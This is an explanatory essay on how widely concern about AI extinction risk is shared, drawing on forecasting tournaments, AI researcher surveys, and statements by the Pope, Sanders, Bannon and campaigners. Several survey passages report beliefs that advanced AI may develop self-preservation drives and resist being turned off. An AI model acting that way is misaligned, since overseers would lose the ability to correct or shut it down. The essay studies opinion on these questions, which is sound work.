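Some sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One considered a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same government response as a 25% chance. Similarly, when the organisers of the larger tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among different risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing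 $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts to reduce these risks.

The superforecasters largely shared the community's view of which risk deserved more attention, but rejected its estimate of how likely that risk was. This is evidence against the claim that only an unusual group would prioritize AI. It is not conclusive, because the superforecasters who dismissed the subject altogether had declined to take part.

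### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered AI and other subjects, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

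On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further out. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that came about, while experts had given 24.6%. Four results lie behind these averages:

| What AI systems achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
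|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would require the questions to be independent.

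The experts' advantage on AI is still real, and it fits an earlier observation by Karger. Superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost about $35 million, while experts had predicted about $65 million. Karger expected both figures to prove too low, which would make the experts' figure the closer one.

### From progress to extinction

The two groups' disagreement about extinction did not come mainly from disagreement about progress, so the experts' better record on progress is not strong evidence for their view of extinction. Karger and his colleagues compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few differences in their short-term forecasts.

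After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If nearly all the danger comes from AGI arriving by 2070, these figures imply that superforecasters gave that about a 23% chance (0.225 ÷ 1) and experts about 33% (2 ÷ 6). It is then possible to see what would happen if the superforecasters adopted part of the experts' view:

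- With the experts' view of when AGI will arrive, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 0.33%.
- With the experts' view of how dangerous AGI would be, it would rise to about 1.35%.

The calculation is crude because medians do not combine this simply and the later question did not specify the cause of extinction. But the difference between the two results is large. Most of the disagreement concerned what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, which a mathematics test does not measure.

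The forecasts about progress are still some evidence about extinction. The sceptics in the follow-up project assumed that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption led superforecasters to underestimate AI's progress, it may also have led them to underestimate the danger. But someone who misjudges how fast a technology will advance can still be right that governments and companies will keep it under control.

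### A community's prior, or slow generalists

One interpretation of the gap is that the experts arrived with a belief that people outside their community do not share. The way they were recruited supports this, as do the appeals to Ord's book and the fact that the most worried participants tended to overestimate how worried everyone else was. The superforecasters were not persuaded after hearing the community's arguments for four months, even though the tournament offered money for the most useful explanations.

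However, effective altruists alone probably did not produce the AI experts' median of 3%. If the AI experts resembled the experts as a whole, 58% of them had never been to a meetup. Had all of those people given estimates below 1%, the median would also have been below 1%. But ties to the movement may have been more common in AI than in the other fields, and people can absorb a community's ideas from its websites without meeting anyone. Comparing the AI experts who had attended a meetup with those who had not would be a more direct test, although each group would contain only about 15 people.

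The other interpretation is that superforecasters were slow to adjust to an unprecedented technology. They earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and protests, where assuming that things will go on much as before usually works. They agreed with the experts about asteroids, where past frequencies are a guide, but disagreed about AI, which has no such record. This interpretation would also predict the low probabilities they gave to the mathematics and language results.

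Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates of AI risk. A reader of FRI's announcement noted that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in Scott Alexander's prediction contests and gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that these were only a few cases and that ties to the AI safety community might explain them. The tournament has the same difficulty, because many people who practise forecasting and think hard about AI belong to that community or read its work.

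Both interpretations could be partly true. The experts may have inherited a starting estimate that was too high, while the superforecasters held on to one that was too low. Karger stresses that the truth doesn't have to lie between 0.38% and 3%, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He thinks a future study should first clearly define a population of experts, such as people who have published computer science papers, and then sample from it. Readers would then know whom the experts represented, and many more of those experts would have no connection with effective altruism.

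## AI researchers outside the community

Few researchers who publish at leading AI conferences belong to the AI safety community, so their opinions help show whether the fear of catastrophe is confined to it. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times since 2016. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% in 2023 and 10% in late 2024. People outside the community therefore take the danger seriously too. But most AI researchers resemble the community's members in sex and training, and their estimates depend partly on how AI Impacts asked for them.

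### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts sent a survey invitation to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five large conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. The invitation did not mention risk. In a trial, people offered $50 responded much more often than people offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

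Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but lose control of their future.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
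| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median was 5% among both academics and people in industry. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, although their question did not include disempowerment.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so publicity after the release of ChatGPT does not explain these figures. However, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, so some respondents may have taken the idea from the community without joining it.

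### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first question in the table rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10%, based on 1,489 answers.

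The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which exaggerates the change in respondents' views. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this far when a few more choose 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51% for the three questions combined, a rise of at most ten points.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 2024 answers had a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%. If five researchers answered 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, the median would be 10% and the mean 18.4%. Changing the highest answer to 25% would lower the mean to 12.4% and leave the median at 10%. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks, but the answers vary too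 widely for either the community or its critics to claim that an expert consensus supports them.

The fourth survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences, and its answers were nearly two years old when published. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is too small to show a trend.

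### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not respond, and a modest difference between them and the respondents could change the result. In a separate question that went to nearly everyone, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines came to outperform people at every task. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of the non-respondents agreed:

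0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × 48.6% ≈ 50%

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is this large. Most people deciding whether to open the survey could not have known that it would mention extinction, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had not taken part because of their opinions. Even if that 10% would all have answered below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 52% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, so the median would not fall below 5%.

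Safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the community's share of the sample. Even if all of these people gave the highest estimates of extinction risk, the median without them would be roughly the present 45th percentile, which was also 5%.

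Answers might be very different in a sample that worried people had chosen to join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range.

AI Impacts has links to the safety community, and Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey, so it is not a neutral pollster. Its methods are still stronger than those of most surveys in this field, and the calculations above depend on response figures rather than on trust in its motives.

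The survey cannot show whether the community's demographic make-up affects its views of AI risk. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted were women, close to the share among LessWrong users, and women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. Comparing these researchers with the community therefore helps separate the effect of belonging to the community from the effect of working in AI, but reveals little about the effect of being a man with a technical education.

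### How wording changes the answers

The answers to the three extinction questions are inconsistent. The median probability was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, which includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered these two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but mentioning a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

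Forecasts of AI progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date for every *occupation* was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

The median answers to the extinction questions were more stable, always 5% or 10%, but none of the questions gave examples of unlikely events for comparison. Such examples enormously reduced estimates in the tournament organisers' survey of the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that they might also lower researchers' estimates, though perhaps by less. The surveys are therefore better evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger than that its probability is near 5% or 10%.

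### Other dangers

Outside researchers worry more about other harms. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for the manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

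These results are compatible with a median extinction estimate of 10%, since someone can think catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still be more concerned about false videos already in circulation. The results suggest that the community differs from other researchers partly in which danger it prioritizes, as critics who complain about neglected harms would expect.

Outside researchers are also divided about how fast AI should develop. Asked in 2024 what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current speed. In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The questions differed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two groups disagree about policy.

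### Researchers educated in Asia

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 who had undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment, twice the median for those with degrees from North America or Europe. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if fear of AI came mainly from the culture of Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area.

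Those researchers were 84% as likely as average to respond, so the survey's overall result slightly underweights their answers. About one in ten effective altruists identifies as Asian. Based on the survey's figures, recruiting more researchers from Asia would be at least as likely to raise the community's estimates as to lower them.

The regional gap is not well established. On the separate question about extremely bad outcomes, researchers in Asia and North America gave the same median estimate, 5%. In the 2022 survey, North American researchers were more worried than those in Asia. "Asia" also combines countries with very different politics and AI industries, and everyone in the sample had published in the same few international venues.

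### Does thinking about AI make people worry?

In the 2023 survey, respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment. Those who said they had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%.

Thinking about AI risk may have raised the community's estimates of it. A researcher who assumes that engineers could switch off a dangerous system might become less confident after reading an argument that the system would try to prevent this. In that case, other researchers might come to share the community's concern if they spent longer on the subject.

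But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the danger. The same gap would appear even if nobody's opinion ever changed, as long as worried researchers read more about AI risk than calm ones did. Friends in the community could also lead someone both to think about AI more and to give a higher estimate of the risk. Only repeated surveys of the same people could distinguish these explanations.

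Whichever explanation is right, the gap is small compared with the differences among individual researchers. Both groups had a median of 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes, so even people who had barely considered the subject saw a meaningful risk. Their answers are the least likely to reflect the community's influence, but they are also the least informed, since one of the responses that placed people in this group was that they could not remember ever thinking about it.

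### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked more closely at the reasons for disagreement. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from one major conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to go together in two sets. In one, AI is a "controllable tool," future systems will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off if they misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. These correlations do not prove that experts form two separate camps, because the same pattern would appear if most people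 stood somewhere in the middle, with a few at either end.

The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
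| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers are very rough because they come from ten people at most. Still, the groups differed much less over whether AI would try to preserve itself than over whether people could turn it off.

Overall, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have considered them both overstated and worth researchers' concern.

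### Familiarity or membership

Respondents also rated their knowledge of several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system designed to cure a disease and one designed to make money would both do better with more computing power and if nobody switched them off. 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

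People who knew AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence tended to be more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the link is weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 respondents were familiar with it, and about four of them agreed. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then 25% of the other 16 did. The remaining gap, between 25% and 41%, could easily be due to chance.

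The measure of familiarity also partly reflects contact with the community. One of the four safety terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone who recognises that phrase has probably spent time on LessWrong or with people who have. A researcher can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives.

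Sceptics could also make the argument from ignorance against the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning and might fear AI partly because they understand less about how it works. Neither correlation shows which kind of knowledge leads to better judgment about systems that do not yet exist.

Field also tested whether arguments change minds by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinion. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, so the result may not apply to months of study.

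Unfamiliarity cannot explain every sceptic's view. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate learned the case for concern well but barely changed their estimates. They distrusted long theoretical arguments, and a researcher who shares that distrust could learn every term in Field's survey without becoming more concerned.

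## Religious, political and public groups that share the concern

Pope Leo XIV, two prominent American evangelicals, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon have all called for limits on advanced AI. Their support suggests that people can fear an AI catastrophe without sharing the AI safety community's tendency to be young, secular, male and consequentialist. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, because many of these people heard about the danger from campaigners or AI experts, and some of them have a different danger in mind.

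A list of unlikely supporters also can't show that the traits make no difference. As with the eminent scientists who fear AI, a large enough group will include some believers even if the belief is rare in it. Measuring the effect of the traits requires polls or experiments that compare how common the belief is among people with and without them.

### What the signatories endorsed

A public statement against superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, has the broadest list of supporters. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the organiser as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong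 public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

Bannon and another conservative broadcaster, Glenn Beck, signed the letter. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on AI. In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute presented Bannon's and Rice's signatures as a surprising sign of agreement between the parties.

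The sentence they signed doesn't mention extinction. The introduction above it does, at the end of a list of concerns that also includes economic obsolescence, national security and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Someone could sign to protect jobs, or because they think companies should not make such a decision without public consent. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 was explicitly about the risk of extinction.

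The signatories' own comments show more clearly what worried them. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several people from outside AI research:

| Signatory | Danger described |
|---|---|
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Smarter-than-human machines that "nobody knows how to control" |
| Walter Kim, evangelical leader | A race to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control" |
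| Stephen Fry, actor | A power that people could "neither understand nor control" |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | A threat to "the very foundations of our common humanity" |
| Prince Harry | AI that replaces humanity instead of serving it |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that imitates people, grooms children and serves adverts |

The two evangelicals' views come closest to the AI safety community's concern about losing control of AI. Moore also called the creation of such machines immoral, an objection that would remain even if engineers made them safe. But two leaders' comments don't establish what evangelicals in general think, and these were personal statements rather than church resolutions.

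Their wording suggests that they did not all reach this view separately. Moore, Gordon-Levitt and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all contrasted superintelligence with useful AI "tools", as does the institute's introduction to the statement. They may have taken the distinction from the institute's material, or the institute may have picked comments that matched its message.

### The Vatican

Leo is a 71-year-old priest whose Church teaches that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. He therefore lacks most of the traits typical of the AI safety community, although, like many of its members, he is a man with a degree in mathematics.

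The Vatican was warning about AI before Leo became pope. According to Cyprus Mail's *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026), it held two conferences on the subject in 2019, and Pope Francis said at one that misinformation spread by AI could set off a world war. In 2020 the Vatican joined Microsoft, IBM and others in calling for AI that was not aimed only at increasing profit or gradually replacing workers. Benanti traces the Vatican's campaign against autonomous weapons back decades, and compares its position on AI to the popes' long opposition to nuclear arms. The Church's concern about dangerous machines therefore arose independently of LessWrong.

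The Vatican's next major document, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), did mention the community's main concern. The note, from two Vatican departments, argues that AI lacks intelligence in the full human sense, because human intelligence belongs to a person with a body and a soul. But it also says that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival and that this danger deserves serious attention. The Vatican can therefore reject computationalism and still fear a catastrophe, as one would expect if the argument for AI risk does not depend on a theory of mind. However, the note attributes the idea of an "existential risk" to AI researchers, so the Vatican did not arrive at it independently.

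In May 2026 Pope Leo devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. PauseAI's *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo* quotes the encyclical's statement that "merely regulating it is insufficient; it must be disarmed", and its call for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Leo explained that disarming AI meant preventing it from "dominating humanity". A campaign for a pause could easily read this as support.

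Other reports of the encyclical emphasize a different danger. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) describes it as an attack on the power of large technology companies and a warning about inequality and weaker democracy. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leo told Catholic legislators in August that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, and that he warned of "economic colonialism" and harm to the family. In both accounts, the danger is mostly that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else. Alignment researchers worry more that AI systems will escape everyone's control, including that of the companies. Leo did write that some weapons were already almost beyond human power to govern, but a drone that kills indiscriminately in a war is very different from a machine that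 pursues its own goals.

He addressed the community's concern more directly in September, when reporters on his flight home from France asked him about catastrophic risks from AI. President Donald Trump had earlier called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo wanted political leaders and AI companies to discuss the problem and act on it. He also said that he was not panicking and slept at night.

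Leo's reason was that the concerns of "many of the experts, specialists in AI should be taken seriously". Deferring to experts is a sensible way for a pope to form a view about machine learning, but it means that his opinion adds little to theirs. The Vatican's warnings about war and work look independent of the AI safety community, but only its warning about rogue AI concerns the danger that the community worries about, and that warning is based on experts' testimony.

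Those experts may not belong to the AI safety community, since many other AI researchers also take the risk of extinction seriously. But the Vatican has had contact with people close to that community. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. In September the US bishops' conference set up an AI taskforce after its leaders met company executives. The bishops wrote of "real and present dangers", which does not suggest a focus on superintelligence.

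### Sanders, Bannon and the parties

Sanders shares the community's fear of extinction more clearly than most politicians do. In March 2026 he and the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to ban the building of data centres until Congress passed laws to ensure that AI was "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders talked at length about existential risk at the announcement. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but applied it to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and the cost of electricity.

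Two sponsors of the same bill were therefore worried about different things, though they used the same word. Counting both as politicians alarmed by existential risk would be a mistake.

Bannon's signature on the October statement is harder to interpret, because people could have signed the text for so many reasons. It does show that opposition to superintelligence extends beyond the left, and Trump's "hoax" remark shows that the right is divided. Bannon was once Trump's chief strategist, and they share a party and much of an outlook, so political leaning evidently does not determine a person's view of AI. Similarly, Rethink Priorities polled American adults and found only small differences between Democrats and Republicans over AI risk.

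*UK AI Compass*, a British survey, found a similar mixture of parties. The voters most worried about AI were those who had abandoned the governing Labour Party, and they were splitting between Reform UK on the right and the Greens on the left. Those who had given up on the political system were drawn to Reform, while those who thought someone could still fix it were drawn to the Greens. The survey also found that people in general were wary of letting a handful of Silicon Valley companies shape Britain's future according to their own values. This concern is about concentrated power, and it could be fully justified even if the companies never lost control of an AI system.

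### How far the concern has spread from its source

Sanders met leading members of the community before he announced his bill. Transformer reported that he visited the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February 2026 to talk with Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares. John Sherman, who now runs two groups that warn the public about AI, spent decades in television and says he knew nothing about the subject until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*.

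ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says it has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and that 112 back its campaign. This means that at most about three-quarters of the lawmakers it briefed back the campaign, and it may have started with those most likely to agree.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute also launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for AI regulation in the United States, so later American polls may partly reflect its efforts. The institute also donates to the publisher of Transformer, which covers the subject, according to a disclosure in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

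The strongest version of the charge is that the argument for AI risk can persuade only young secular men. Briefings have won over elderly socialists and cross-party groups of lawmakers, which counts against that claim. The fact that they heard the argument from campaigners doesn't weaken this evidence, because people learn most of what they believe from someone else.

Contact matters much more if someone treats the variety of supporters as evidence that the argument is sound. Ten groups that each noticed the danger for themselves would provide ten partly separate checks, but if they all relied on the same few experts, they might be repeating one mistake. Similarly, a hundred forecasters with highly correlated errors can be only as informative as two independent ones. Popes and senators also have no private evidence about how advanced AI will behave.

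Widely shared fears have turned out to be wrong before. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s because of overpopulation. Americans of both parties took the population problem seriously, and Richard Nixon, a Republican president, sent Congress a special message about it in 1969. But this agreement had no bearing on how much food farmers could grow, and famines on the scale Ehrlich predicted did not follow.

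ControlAI could help measure how much personal traits affect views of AI risk. It could brief lawmakers in random order and ask all of them for their views before the briefings began and again halfway through. The difference at the halfway point between lawmakers who had been briefed and those who had not would show the effect of the briefings. Comparing that effect between religious and secular lawmakers, or between men and women, would show whether some kinds of people are more easily persuaded. But most lawmakers are middle-aged graduates, so the results might not apply to everyone else.

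### What the public means by worry

In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

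That conclusion goes too far. The 95% would also include people who were unsure, or who wanted light regulation and rapid progress. The 64% figure is a better guide, but it does not show that most Americans expect a catastrophe. Most people would probably say that an airline should not fly a new aircraft until engineers agree it is safe, even if they did not think it was likely to crash. Hardin does not break down the results by party or religion, so the results do not show whether secular people were more worried than believers.

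Relatively few people think of AI when asked what might cause human extinction. One survey asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years. Of those surveyed, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons and 37% pandemics. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Since respondents could give only three answers, many who didn't name AI may still have considered it dangerous, but less so than the threats they named.

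Much of the public's unease concerns everyday matters. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a report that used a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults. In the survey, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, mainly because of privacy and security, and some of these people felt positive about AI. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, describes a growing coalition against AI that includes protesters worried about extreme risks as well as people fighting over copyright and children's safety, according to a summary published by Wired-Gov.

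Counting all these people as sharing the community's concern would make it look far more popular than it is. A songwriter who objects to companies training AI on her songs opposes the AI industry, but may never have thought about whether a machine could escape human control.

### A trial of which dangers move people

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial of how different harms from AI affect people's willingness to act. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and combined their responses into an index. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

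The top score was exactly 100, so the index probably ranks the harms relative to one another, and a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so they were not indifferent to AI.

Because readers were randomly assigned, differences in their politics or personality are unlikely to explain the ranking, but differences in the quality of the texts might. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an earlier funding proposal for this kind of experiment, Social Change Lab says its founder had worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors. People with that background may be especially good at describing environmental damage. But the proposal was written to help AI safety campaigners, so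 the group had no obvious reason to make extinction look unimportant.

Willingness to act is also different from belief about risk. A local data centre is a specific target that residents may be able to stop by objecting to the planning application. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a higher water bill could still decide to attend a public meeting only about the water bill. The trial therefore shows that the public responds to AI's harms in a different order from the AI safety community, but not that the public considers extinction unlikely.

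Protests seem to follow a similar pattern. About 300 people attended the largest demonstration PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest. The statement against superintelligence has also attracted far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition, but people can sign it from anywhere in the world, which is easier still, so the Pennsylvania figure remains impressive for one town.

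*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act. Messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group, and existential risk also ranked last in Seismic's 2025 poll.

These results count against a simple demographic explanation of the community's priorities. Extinction came last among the young people and the men in these samples too, but they should have ranked it higher than others did if being young or male led people to put it first. Whatever makes alignment researchers unusual must be narrower than age or sex, such as a taste for abstract argument, particular moral views, or long exposure to the case for AI risk. However, the samples were probably too small to examine combinations of traits, and young male programmers without a religion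 might have answered differently from young men in general.

### Whether a wider coalition would change the agenda

Some members of the community want to work with people whose main concerns are jobs, children or data centres. According to Transformer, when interviewers asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes the community was making, their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". An alliance with parents and trade unions would bring in people who notice other harms. People disagree about whether the danger of extinction would then remain on the agenda.

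Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects concern about AI risk to drop out of the demands of an alliance with environmental and labour groups. He points out that these groups have larger lobbies and more supporters, so they would get their way whenever the allies had to choose between demands. The demands that attract crowds, such as a halt to data centres, do not necessarily make good policy, and he worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the AI safety community's reputation for expertise.

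Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will pass laws on AI whether or not the community takes part. He argues that organised groups will shape those laws, and that the laws will omit the community's concerns if it stays out of politics. People who protest about jobs may also fear much worse harms. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners must take "side roads" through subjects people already care about.

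Research on public opinion gives McCoy and Sherman some support. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The finding also weakens the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and other present harms.

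But lawmakers find it harder than voters to hold several concerns at once, because they have to bargain over a limited set of demands in each bill. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez fits Leicht's prediction fairly well. Transformer notes that the bill never defines "safe" and does not explain how to reach an international treaty, which a lasting halt to dangerous AI would probably need. Transformer also describes safety advocates as a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. They are not always welcome in it, since Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

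In a similar example on the right, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies in March 2026 to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI. The plan was to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm, with a focus on dangerous companion apps. The institute gained an ally who would probably have had little interest in an academic discussion of superintelligence, but the work they agreed on concerned existing chatbots.

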